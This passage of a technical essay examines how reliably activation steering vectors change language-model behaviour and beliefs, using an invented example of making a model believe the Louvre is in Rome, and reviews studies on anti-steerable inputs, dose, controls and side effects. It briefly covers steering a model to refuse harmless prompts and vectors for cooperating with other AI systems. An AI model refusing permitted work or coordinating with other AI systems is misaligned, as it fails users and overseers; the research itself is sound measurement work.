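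The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer for both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so steerability seems to depend heavily on the behavior and on the questions that define it. The vectors mostly kept working when instructions came before the questions, such as telling the model that humans are watching it, though they worked somewhat less well on average. They transferred better between two settings when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both, although this relation was weak. The relation makes it harder to install a false belief, such as that the Louvre is in Rome, because the unsteered model seldom behaves as if the belief were true.

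### Agreement and separation in the training data

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would help. They varied whether the prompt already contained the answer, whether it included an instruction encouraging or discouraging the behavior, and whether five worked examples came first. They used seven of the eight combinations, leaving out the prompt with none of the three because it gives nothing to contrast. For each combination, they built vectors for 36 datasets of the same kind and tested them on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

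Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test inputs, with the share ranging from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst. No prompt type was clearly better than the others, although the steering vectors they produced for the same behavior were quite different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is directional agreement. Each training pair gives a difference Δ_i, which is the activation with the behavior minus the activation without it. The steering vector v is the average of these differences, and agreement is the average cosine between Δ_i and v. If every Δ_i consisted of a shared part and an equally long random part perpendicular to it, agreement would be about 0.71. If the random part were three times as long as the shared part, agreement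 would be about 0.32, and v would poorly describe any single pair's difference.

The other property is separation along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected the activations onto the line through the two group averages and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and about 2 percent of each group falls on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1 and 31 percent falls on the wrong side. Higher agreement and higher separation were both associated with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

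Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that between 9.5 and 22.5 percent of inputs in the six most steerable datasets were anti-steerable, depending on the prompt type. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the inputs were anti-steerable, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

The thesis also contains evidence that agreement tends to accompany good steering but does not cause it. Training prompts with instructions produced much higher agreement than plain ones, but no better steering. This is probably because the instructions for a dataset add much the same difference to every pair, which raises the agreement without adding information about the behavior to the vector.

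Braun concludes that steering fails when a single straight direction is too simple to capture how the model represents the behavior. That may be right, but a poorly chosen direction would produce similar results. In the hard datasets, where the two groups overlapped along v, a logistic regression classifier found another direction that separated them almost completely. This doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the thesis measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifier. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even randomly labeled ones.

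Vectors from different prompt types were largely consistent in which datasets they could steer, with many correlations above 0.8. The most important result for belief steering is that they were much less consistent in which inputs within a dataset responded. Vectors trained on worked examples alone even had negative correlations with many of the others. An input that is anti-steerable with one vector may therefore respond normally to a different vector for the same behavior.

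### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

Agreement, separation and how directly the vector favors the target word through the output weights can all help flag a difficult dataset, but they don't identify which prompts will fail. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these failures from the model's activations at the start of its response. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, such as using emojis, giving an explicit warning or mentioning machine learning. Using 50 prompts, two kinds of vector and up to 45 doses, they generated 1.4 million responses. A language model labeled each response as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the response no longer answers the prompt coherently).

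As steering strength increased, outputs went from under-steered to successfully steered to over-steered. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no effect to incoherent output.

Their predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

1. Generate the first few tokens of a response with steering.
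2. Run the same tokens through the model again without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers and tokens, recording how far steering moved them and in which direction.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.8 on concepts it had trained on and 0.72 on new ones. A perfect score is 1, and the score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three outcomes. SteerBoost was best at detecting over-steering. It misclassified 20 to 37 percent of successful cases as under-steering, its most common mistake.

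The direction of the change in the activations predicted whether an input would respond better than the size of the change did. The strongest predictors were how closely the steered activations, and the change steering caused in them, aligned with the steering vector v. This fits the idea that the model's later layers process the added vector differently on different prompts, and that steering has less effect when those layers turn the change away from its intended direction. However, the evidence is only correlational, and the concepts tested were styles and topics rather than facts.

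The first two generated tokens supplied over 75 percent of the predictor's information, but this may not hold for larger models. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines how Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself at intermediate steering strengths. A response might therefore start off topic and return to it, so scoring only the first token could give a different answer about whether steering worked than scoring the whole response.

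### Prompts that resist ordinary doses

Some inputs hardly respond to steering in either direction. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) presents a method that draws several steering strengths at random and chooses between them by how they change the answer margin. In tests on ten datasets from the collection Tan and colleagues used, about a quarter of the prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always shifted these prompts, but the model's text then drifted off topic or became incoherent.

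Becker and colleagues call these prompts anti-steerable too, which blurs a useful distinction. Stronger steering may shift a prompt with a slope near zero, but it will move one with a negative slope further in the wrong direction. Their threshold for an effective shift was also low. A change of 0.2 in the logit difference multiplies the odds by 1.2, so the prompts that fell short of it barely responded.

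They also argue that success does not rise in proportion to the dose, because accuracy was lower on some datasets that received a higher dose. This is weak evidence, since it compares different datasets, each at its own selected dose. Testing the effect of the dose requires varying it on the same prompts.

They also tested vectors on questions about cooperating with other AI systems. The vector built for that behavior moved 44.8 percent of the prompts in the intended direction, about what chance would give, while a vector built from questions about accepting a more helpful, honest and harmless goal moved 76.6 percent. The two behaviors may share a representation, or the second vector may favor an answer that more often happened to be the intended one. In either case, moving prompts in the intended direction is weak evidence that a vector represents the target behavior.

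### Separating the causes

**Starting confidence.** As with the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower, two inputs can shift equally and still give different answers after steering. If the log-odds follow a straight line, the answer flips at a dose of

α_flip = −L(0) / s

With a slope of 3 log-odds per unit of dose, a prompt that starts at log-odds of −2 flips at a dose of 0.67, and one that starts at −7 flips at 2.33. Comparing slopes instead of changed answers removes the effect of these different starting points. Confidence might also affect the slope. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, directions for truth had larger effects on questions the model was already confident about. Plotting each input's slope against its unsteered log-odds would show whether the two are related.

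**Saturation.** Probabilities stop responding near 0 and 1, but they can also rise and then fall. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which the steered activation goes straight to the output. Let M(z) be the amount that one unit of dose adds to the logit of token z, leaving out any amount common to all tokens. Steering then turns the probability p(z) into

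p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ_w p(w) e^(αM(w))

The probability of z rises as long as M(z) is larger than the average of M over the tokens the model currently predicts. That average grows with the dose, so most tokens eventually fall below it. A vector for "Rome" might give "Vatican" an even higher M, in which case the probability of "Rome" would peak and then fall. The position of the peak depends on the prompt, because each prompt starts from different probabilities. Researchers have observed such peaks in real language models as well.

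In this simplified model, however, steering shifts the log-odds of Rome over Paris by α(M(Rome) − M(Paris)) on every prompt, so all inputs would have the same slope and none could be anti-steerable. Saturation can explain why probabilities respond unevenly, but a reversal in log-odds must come from something the simplified model leaves out.

Very large doses may explain why some inputs respond differently from others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, if the vector is added at every position of a real transformer, the output at extreme doses no longer depends on the prompt. Every prompt then ends with the same log-odds. If that common value is +2, a prompt that started at +3 has moved the wrong way, even though the vector favors the intended answer. Slopes should therefore be measured only over the range where the log-odds change roughly linearly with dose. Large doses probably don't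 explain the results of Tan and colleagues, who found similar patterns when they changed the range of doses.

**A direction that fits only some wordings.** The gradient approximation used to forecast side effects also applies to the target's own prompts. For small doses, the slope for input i is about

s_i ≈ ⟨v, g_i⟩

with g_i again the gradient of the input's log-odds. An input is anti-steerable when v and g_i are more than 90 degrees apart. The average slope depends only on the average gradient, so v can fit the average well and still oppose some of the individual inputs. Of the four causes, this one explains reversals at small doses most directly. It is also easy to check, since computing g_i takes one backward pass per prompt.

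Rewording a prompt changes its activations even when the meaning stays the same. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) finds that how far a model's answers to two such prompts can differ depends mainly on the distance between the prompts' activations. If the unsteered model already processes two wordings differently, we have little reason to expect one steering vector to affect them equally.

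**Noise in single measurements.** The log-odds for the next token involve no random sampling, so repeating the same prompt gives practically the same number. But a slope measured from one phrasing may reflect incidental features of the prompt, such as the order of its options or a stray comma. Measuring five or ten trivial variants of each wording shows how much the slope varies when nothing important changes. If it varies as much between variants as between wordings, it is too early to call one wording resistant. Generated text adds more noise. Judging by their total, Fan and colleagues collected only one response for each combination of model, vector, concept, prompt and dose, so any one label near a boundary could be due to chance.

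### When paraphrases disagree

At a dose of 1, the invented model above answers "Rome" to three of the six questions about the Louvre and "Paris" to the other three. A belief is a probability that stays consistent across wordings, so steering has left this model with no single belief about where the Louvre is. An average shift of 2.5 describes a change in belief only if most paraphrases shifted by about 2.5.

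The target's result should therefore include the spread of slopes over many paraphrases, the anti-steerable fraction and the share of paraphrases that ended on each side of zero. These paraphrases should not be ones the researcher used to build the vector or choose the dose. It also helps to measure how consistent the unsteered model was, because a model whose answers already varied with the wording had no firm belief.

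As with answer formats, a neighbor that doesn't move is evidence of specificity only if steering moved the target under the same wording. The model may still answer "Paris" to "Which city is home to the Eiffel Tower?", but the table shows that steering didn't move the Louvre toward Rome with that wording either. If a wording reverses the result for both buildings, the cause is probably the wording and not what the model believes about either one.

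### What a higher dose costs

Raising the dose until unresponsive paraphrases flip can push other prompts far past the point where they flip. For example, a hypothetical seventh wording with starting log-odds of −4 and a slope of 1 would flip only at a dose of 4. The Eiffel Tower prompt in the earlier example started at −6.9 and moved by 4.7 per unit of dose, so it would already have flipped at about 1.5. At a dose of 4, its log-odds would be +11.9, and the model would be almost certain that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

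General damage also grows quickly with the dose. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory, a small dose adds to the model's average error in predicting ordinary text in proportion to the square of the dose, so doubling the dose quadruples the damage. They measured the error on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero in every model, with a plateau at large doses.

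*Genesis Steering* (2026) shows how the last few inputs can account for most of the downside of steering. One of its experiments steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse 100 harmless prompts. The table compares two vectors, each built from a different set of 128 training examples.

| Dose | Vector A, refused | Vector A, degenerate text | Vector B, refused | Vector B, degenerate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
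| 4 | 17% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| 6 | 51% | 10% | 53% | 0% |
| 8 | 81% | 34% | 85% | 2% |
| 10 | 83% | 83% | 91% | 29% |
| 12 | 63% | 99% | 74% | 77% |

Raising vector A's dose from 8 to 10 produced two more refusals, well within the margin of error, while the share of degenerate text rose from 34 to 83 percent. At a dose of 10, at least 66 of the 100 responses must have been both refusals and degenerate, so the success rate no longer measured anything useful. With vector B at a dose of 8, the model refused more prompts than it did with vector A at any dose, and produced almost no degenerate text. Using a better vector can therefore change the response to resistant inputs with less degenerate text than raising the dose of a poor one.

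Another option is to choose the dose separately for each input. Fan and colleagues used SteerBoost to choose which 20 doses to try for each prompt, and achieved about 98 percent of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. But a rule that sets the dose also acts as a gate in an off-target check, because it can give prompts about neighboring beliefs a lower dose and so hide the vector's effect on them. A fair test of the vector therefore also runs those prompts at the doses that the target's prompts received, including the highest.

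If every input must get the same dose, the researcher can set a limit in advance on how far the neighbors may shift and use the largest dose that stays within it. The model's answers to some paraphrases will probably not change at that dose. This is worth reporting because it means the vector cannot change the belief in all its wordings without shifting other beliefs past the limit.

### Shifts that cancel out

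Neighbors can respond as unevenly as the target does. When they do, their average shift is misleading. The table compares three invented vectors, each tested on ten neighbors. Positive numbers are log-odds shifts toward Rome.

| Shifts of the ten neighbors (invented) | Mean shift | Mean absolute shift | Largest absolute shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten move by +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Five move by +3 and five by −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
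| Nine stay put and one moves by +10 | +1 | 1 | 10 |

The mean absolute shift reveals the cancellation in the second row, but it doesn't distinguish the first vector from the third. The first vector shifts every neighbor slightly toward Rome, as a bias toward that word would. The third leaves nearly all the neighbors unchanged but badly changes one, perhaps because that neighbor's representation overlaps with the Louvre's. Only the individual shifts show which of these problems a vector has, and the two need different fixes.

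A negative shift also counts as an off-target shift. A model that becomes much surer that the Musée d'Orsay is in Paris has changed its belief about that museum. Such changes don't show up in a pass-or-fail score because the model's answer is still correct.

Absolute shifts need a baseline because positive and negative fluctuations don't cancel out when their signs are dropped. If fluctuations alone produce normally distributed shifts in the neighbors' log-odds, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean absolute shift will be about 0.4. One baseline is the mean absolute shift that random vectors of the same length cause in the same neighbors. Another is the mean absolute shift when the neighbors are trivially reworded without steering, the same way the target was reworded to measure noise.

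## Telling a targeted change from general disruption

Steering can damage the model, and damage alone can raise the probability of "The Louvre is in Rome" because that statement starts out so improbable. To detect this, researchers compare the steering vector with random vectors of the same length, measure how much the model's predictions change on unrelated text, and check its fluency and benchmark scores. Each of these checks misses some damage that another would catch.

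### Random and orthogonal vectors

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They added the probe's direction at every token while Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 617 other questions from the set. The error rate moved by 9.1 percentage points in the intended direction. A random vector of the same length moved it by −0.8 points, and one perpendicular to the probe's direction moved it by −0.3.

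The 9.1 points are the difference in error rate between the strongest negative and strongest positive doses. The model was wrong 61 percent of the time at a dose of −5, 56 percent without steering and 52 percent at +5. Steering toward correctness therefore lowered the error rate by about 4 points compared with no steering.

A difference between two opposite doses can also hide damage. If a random vector raised the error rate from 56 to 66 percent at both −5 and +5, the difference would be zero. Writing E(α) for the error rate at dose α, the two kinds of change can be separated:

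directional part = ½[E(α) − E(−α)]

symmetric part = ½[E(α) + E(−α)] − E(0)

For the correctness vector at a dose of 5, the directional part is ½(52 − 61) = −4.5 points and the symmetric part is ½(52 + 61) − 56 = 0.5 points. Almost all of the change depended on the vector's sign, which is evidence against general damage. Cho and colleagues also found that the error rate stayed close to its unsteered value at every dose of the control vectors. The doses were evidently too small for an arbitrary vector to do harm, so the experiment can't show what a larger dose would do.

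Random vectors and vectors orthogonal to the steering vector are nearly the same control. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the steering vector typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2-7B. A random vector is therefore almost orthogonal to the steering vector, and reporting both controls adds little.

In some experiments, orthogonal vectors have large effects. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, asked five models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and had them write out their reasoning before answering. They took the average activations just before the reasoning began for "yes" answers, subtracted the average for "no" answers, and added the resulting vector at every later token. In every model and task, this vector flipped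 more answers than orthogonal vectors of the same length. But the orthogonal vectors also flipped many answers, and their flip rate generally leveled off at around 50 percent.

Cox and colleagues attribute this to guessing. A model that can no longer work out an answer will still pick its original one half the time. If a share g of the answers become guesses, the flip rate is g/2, so guessing on 60 percent of the questions flips 30 percent of all answers. Guessing can't push the flip rate much above 50 percent on a balanced two-way task, but an answer bias can.

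The researchers tested the steering vector only on questions the model had answered correctly, but tested the orthogonal vectors on 50 random questions, including some it had answered incorrectly. Wrong answers probably flip more easily, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect of the orthogonal vectors. The flip rates also exclude responses without a readable answer, which became more common at high doses. If 60 of 100 responses were unreadable and 30 of the other 40 flipped, the flip rate would be 75 percent, even though only 30 percent of all responses flipped. Unreadable responses should therefore be counted as a separate outcome.

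The larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, showed the widest gap between the effects of the steering vector and those of the orthogonal vectors, mainly because the orthogonal vectors disturbed them less. So a random-vector control may become easier to beat as models grow, even if steering vectors don't become more precise.

The content of the reasoning also gives evidence about whether the change was targeted. One model, steered toward "plausible", wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to justify its answer. A badly damaged model would be unlikely to produce a falsehood that fits its conclusion so well. With stronger steering, however, more of the flipped answers followed reasoning that was false and irrelevant to the conclusion. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that the vector may have biased the final answer directly, because they were still adding it as the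 model wrote the answer.

### Reading the controls in the false-belief study

Sahin and colleagues used stricter controls in their November 2026 study of stories about a moved object. The character sees the move in true-belief prompts and misses it in false-belief prompts. The researchers added their vector to the true-belief prompts or subtracted it from the false-belief prompts, at the same dose of 4 as before. The table shows how often the model then named the correct location. Each column covers 225 prompts, and all the vectors have the same length.

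| Vector | Accuracy when added to true-belief prompts | Accuracy when subtracted from false-belief prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| False-belief average minus true-belief average | 64.4% | 94.2% |
| Random | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| Same recipe with shuffled labels | 78.2% | 92.0% |
| Built from 30 other attention heads | 97.8% | 93.3% |

Adding the real vector lowered accuracy by 28.5 points, and adding the random vector lowered it by 7.1. The vector with shuffled labels, which should contain no information about belief, lowered it by 14.7, about half as much as the real one. Its advantage over a random vector as a control is probably that it comes from real activations, so it points in directions that affect the later layers. It may also contain some of the real vector by accident, because shuffling rarely balances the groups perfectly and rescaling the result to full length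 magnifies any imbalance. Sahin and colleagues describe only one draw of each control. A few dozen draws would show how much of the difference between the two controls' accuracies, 85.8 for random and 78.2 for shuffled, was due to chance.

Two of the three control vectors lowered accuracy more than subtracting the real vector did, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the subtraction had a specific effect. But subtraction raised the log-odds of the wrong location over the right one by 13.5 on average, compared with 5.4 for addition. Most answers stayed correct because the model had initially given them very high probability. Sahin and colleagues don't report this shift for the control vectors, so it is unclear how much of the 13.5 was specific to the real vector.

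The wrong answers help to identify damage. At a dose of 4, 31.1 percent of answers to the true-belief prompts named the story's other location, which was the intended effect, and 3.6 percent named neither location. At a dose of 6, 10.7 percent named the other location and 58.7 percent named neither. Accuracy was lower at the higher dose, but most of the errors came from disruption. Even a dose of 4 caused some unintended change. Adding the false-belief vector to stories that already involved a false belief should not have changed the answers, but accuracy on those stories fell from 96.9 to 83.1 percent.

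The researchers also tested two sets of 225 prompts that didn't involve beliefs. On a mixture of factual questions, arithmetic, language and code, adding the vector left the most probable next token unchanged 98.7 percent of the time. On simple questions about where something was, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.900 to 0.634. Testing only the mixed prompts would have made the vector look almost harmless.

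If the probability lost in the drop to 0.634 went to the places where the objects used to be, the vector's effect had spread from questions about characters' beliefs to questions about the objects themselves. If it went to irrelevant words, the vector had damaged the model's ability to answer. Sahin and colleagues don't report where it went or how a random vector would have changed the answers to the same prompts.

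### Effect per unit of KL divergence

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions, which also captures changes too small to alter the top token, in a score called steering efficiency:

efficiency = ΔP / KL

The table shows three of the concepts that the study steered in Gemma-2-2B. ΔP is the increase in the target word's probability, and KL is the divergence on 50 unrelated prompts.

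| Concept | Vector length | ΔP | KL on unrelated prompts | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal or bird | 57.8 | 0.132 | 0.010 | 13.8 |
| Europe or Asia | 112.5 | 0.198 | 0.059 | 3.3 |
| Even or odd | 13.9 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.4 |

The vector for even and odd numbers has a slightly higher efficiency than the one for continents, although it raised the probability of its target by less than one percentage point. Its efficiency is high because the vector is short, and the KL divergence tended to be smaller for shorter vectors (rank correlation of 0.96 across concepts).

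The score favors weak steering for a mathematical reason. KL divergence is zero without steering and can't be negative, so it starts out flat and grows with the square of a small dose. The effect on the target grows in direct proportion to a small dose. With constants a and b,

efficiency ≈ aα / bα² = a / (bα)

Halving the dose therefore roughly doubles the efficiency, so efficiency is a fair comparison only between vectors that move their targets equally far. If these approximations hold, shortening the continent vector to an eighth of its length, about the length of the even-or-odd vector, would reduce ΔP to 0.025 and KL to 0.0009. Its efficiency would then be about 27, eight times that of the even-or-odd vector. The study's two arithmetic results fit the same pattern. Efficiency was 1.9 where ΔP was 0.118 and 0.84 where ΔP was 0.239, although the paper doesn't explain why the two runs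 differ.

KL divergence also depends on which prompts are used. The location questions in the false-belief study are a reason to include prompts close to the target, and to report the results for them separately from those for unrelated prompts.

### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviors closely related to the target, and robust specificity means it still keeps them when conditions change.

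In one experiment close to belief steering, they steered models to answer from a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, the text might state that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. They also tested the models without a text, and with an irrelevant text on a similar topic, such as one about Kentucky winning in 1996. The table shows their results for a difference-of-means vector in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

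| Test | What it measures | Correct before steering | Correct after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text contradicts the model's knowledge | Effect on the target | 55% | 80% |
| MMLU | General specificity | 62% | 60% |
| No text | Control specificity | 42% | 40% |
| Irrelevant text on a similar topic | Robust specificity | 25% | 4% |

In the first row, "correct" means agreeing with the supplied text. The vector seems to have made the model take its answer from any supplied text, relevant or not. The test without text couldn't reveal this because it gave the model nothing to copy. Accuracy with irrelevant text fell by 10 to 25 points across all four models and five steering methods, even though the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve the model's answers when there was no text.

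To test control specificity in the Louvre example, one would ask the model where the Musée d'Orsay is. To test robust specificity, one would ask the same question after a passage about Rome, or after a sentence that mentions the Louvre, as in the harder neighborhood prompts. An intervention could easily pass one test and fail the other.

The experiment also shows why general specificity needs more than one measure. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. With ReFT-r1, a method that trains its steering vector, Qwen's perplexity rose from 3.8 to 14.8, while Qwen's MMLU score rose by a point. MMLU only requires the model to choose among four options, so it can't detect badly written sentences.

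Perplexity also misses some kinds of disruption. A model that repeats one phrase forever can have very low perplexity, because each repetition is easy to predict. Goyal and Daumé mention a similar problem with stock refusals, and used neutral questions to avoid it. A person or another language model still has to read a sample of the steered text.

Benchmark averages also provide almost no evidence about whether steering changed related beliefs, though a stable score is good evidence against broad damage. A vector that made the model place every Paris landmark in Rome, for example, would affect its answers to very few MMLU questions.

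### Steering compared with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) combined many of these measures in an evaluation suite called SteerScope, released in October 2026. They tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model express a given concept, such as a topic or a writing style, while answering ordinary questions. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

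They measured eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, relevance, mathematics and factual knowledge, and changes in social bias and refusals. They divided each loss by the range of its scale, then averaged the eleven results. An average of 0.10 means the measures got worse by an average of 10 percent of their range.

Any activation method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused larger average side effects. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a vector for each layer and a gate that varies the vector's strength between tokens. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

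Yang and colleagues compared whole curves of effect against side effects, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the dose they picked for each method. It also doesn't depend much on weighting the measures equally. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, at any dose, had both a larger effect and smaller side effects than prompting. In over 99.8 percent of draws, none did. When the weights fell mostly on a few measures, the figure was 89 percent for the smaller model and 92 percent for the larger one.

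An average of this kind can hide a severe problem. If an intervention reduced one measure from perfect to zero and left the other ten unchanged, the average would be 1/11, or about 0.09, which is lower than A-PSR's. The individual measures also ranked the methods differently.

The vectors often did more damage in other languages, although their effect on the target did not weaken. Yang and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from English examples and tested it on Gemma-2-2B in English and four other languages. The vector raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. Relevance fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58, all on scales from 0 to 2. In Goyal and Daumé's terms, the vector's effect was robust but its specificity was not.

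Some weak doses of the steering vectors improved performance on MMLU. Reversing those vectors eliminated the gains or turned them into losses, so the improvement depended on the vector's direction and wasn't a general benefit of small disturbances.

The suite tested concepts rather than beliefs, and none of its eleven measures resembles a test of neighboring facts. Any method that makes a model mention an unrelated topic is also likely to make its answers less relevant. Prompting is still a useful baseline for belief steering. A researcher could write "The Louvre is in Rome" in the prompt, run all the test statements, and compare the results with those from a vector that shifts the target belief by the same amount. If the vector shifts the neighboring beliefs much more than the prompt does, the extra shift comes from the method rather than from what the target belief implies.

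### Four interventions with the same effect on the target

The following example, which uses invented numbers, combines these checks. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether various statements are true or false and measures the log-odds of "true" over "false". The researcher tests four interventions, each at the dose that raises the log-odds for the target paraphrases by an average of 4.0.

| Statements | Average log-odds before | Targeted | Spreading | Answer bias | Disruptive |
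|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target paraphrases, such as "The Louvre is in Rome" | −5.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Entailed facts (positive means the right direction) | −5.1 or +5.1 | +3.3 | +3.4 | +0.1 | +4.1 |
| Neighbors, such as "The Musée d'Orsay is in Rome" | −5.3 | +0.1 | +3.0 | +3.9 | +4.2 |
| False claims with the same answer, such as "The Sydney Opera House is in Cairo" | −5.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +4.1 | +4.4 |
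| Unrelated facts, such as "Seven times eight is 56" | +6.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +3.9 | −4.8 |

The target row is identical for all four interventions, so it can't distinguish them. The entailed facts identify the answer bias, because half of them should become true, such as "The Louvre is in Italy", and half false, such as "The Louvre's main building is in France". A push toward "true" helps with one half and hurts with the other, so the average is near zero.

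Disruption scores surprisingly well on the entailed facts. In this example, it shrinks every log-odds by 80 percent, so false statements become more probable and true ones less probable. A targeted change should reverse the model's beliefs about the entailed facts, so a loss of confidence in them looks like partial success. The unrelated facts show the disruption, because the model also becomes much less sure that seven times eight is 56. Answer bias instead makes the model more sure of the unrelated facts.

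The spreading intervention moves the neighbors by 3.0 but does not move the Sydney claim or the unrelated facts. If the battery did not include neighbors, we could not tell this intervention from a targeted change.

Two further numbers summarize how well each intervention separates the target from its neighbors. The first is the difference between the average shifts of the target items and the neighbors. The second is the chance that a randomly chosen target item moved more than a randomly chosen neighbor, calculated by comparing every target item with every neighbor and counting ties as half.

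| Intervention | Shifts of five target items | Shifts of five neighbors | Difference in averages | Chance that the target item moved more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 5.0, 4.6, 4.2, 3.6, 2.6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, −0.3 | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| Spreading | 4.8, 4.4, 4.1, 3.7, 3.0 | 4.2, 3.9, 3.1, 2.5, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Answer bias | 4.4, 4.2, 4.0, 3.8, 3.6 | 4.5, 4.3, 3.9, 3.7, 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |
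| Disruptive | 6.1, 5.2, 4.3, 2.9, 1.5 | 6.4, 5.5, 4.0, 3.2, 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.44 |

For the spreading intervention, the five target items moved more than 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2 of the five neighbors, respectively. The target item therefore moved more in 19 of the 25 pairs, which gives a value of 0.76. A value of 0.5 means that the intervention doesn't distinguish the target from its neighbors.

The two summaries can disagree. If every target item moved by 3.6 and every neighbor by 3.5, the chance would be 1.00, but the difference would be only 0.1. A single anti-steerable paraphrase that moved by −0.8 would lower the targeted intervention's chance from 1.00 to 0.80, even though the neighbors stayed put. Both calculations also treat a neighbor that moves strongly toward Paris as having moved less than the target, so they are worth repeating with the neighbors' absolute shifts.

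Neither summary uses the entailed facts, so an intervention that changed only the target paraphrases would score about as well as the targeted one.

Comparing interventions that move the target by different amounts could easily mislead. At a fifth of its dose, the spreading intervention would move the neighbors by only about 0.6, which would make it look almost targeted, but it would move the target by only 0.8. To match the effects, the researcher measures each vector at several doses and interpolates to find the dose that moves the target by the chosen amount.

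The size of the chosen effect matters too. An average shift of 4.0 moves the target only from −5.0 to −1.0, so the model still rates most of the paraphrases as more likely false than true. The disruptive intervention could never raise the average by 6.0, to 1.0, because shrinking log-odds toward zero can't take them past zero, just as guessing can't flip more than half of the answers. Requiring the target to end well above even odds therefore rules out pure disruption, but not an answer bias.

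Real vectors will often combine several of these effects. One way to estimate the mixture is to fit a straight line to statements that should stay the same, leaving out the neighbors:

L_after = (1 − k) L_before + b

The constant b estimates the bias toward "true", and k estimates the loss of confidence. The fit can separate the two only if it includes both true and false statements. In the example, the answer bias has b ≈ 4 and k ≈ 0, and the disruptive intervention has b ≈ 0 and k ≈ 0.8. In both cases the line predicts the target's whole shift from −5.0 to −1.0, leaving none to attribute to a change in belief. For the targeted intervention, the line predicts no change, so the whole shift of 4.0 is left over. The spreading intervention also leaves a shift of 4.0 in the target, but it leaves 3.0 in the neighbors as well.

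Real damage may not shrink all log-odds evenly, so the line is only a rough guide. But it fits Taimeskhanov and colleagues' result for extreme doses, where every prompt ends up with the same log-odds, so k is 1.

### Resampling by proposition

With only a few propositions, these summaries can be quite uncertain. Suppose a researcher asks about five neighbors in 20 wordings each. That makes 100 measurements, but the wordings of one proposition tend to move together. If σ_b is the standard deviation between propositions and σ_w the standard deviation between wordings of the same proposition, the standard error of the average shift for m propositions with n wordings each is

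SE = √( σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn) )

If both standard deviations are 1, five neighboring propositions with 20 wordings each give a standard error of 0.46. Treating the 100 measurements as independent would give only 0.14. Adding more wordings barely reduces the standard error, because the first term depends only on the number of propositions.

The bootstrap is a simple way to handle this. The researcher draws propositions at random with replacement, keeps all the wordings of each one together, and recalculates the summary. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form an interval. Each draw should use the same propositions for every vector and dose, so that easy or difficult items affect all of them equally. Yang and colleagues resampled their concepts 5,000 times this way.

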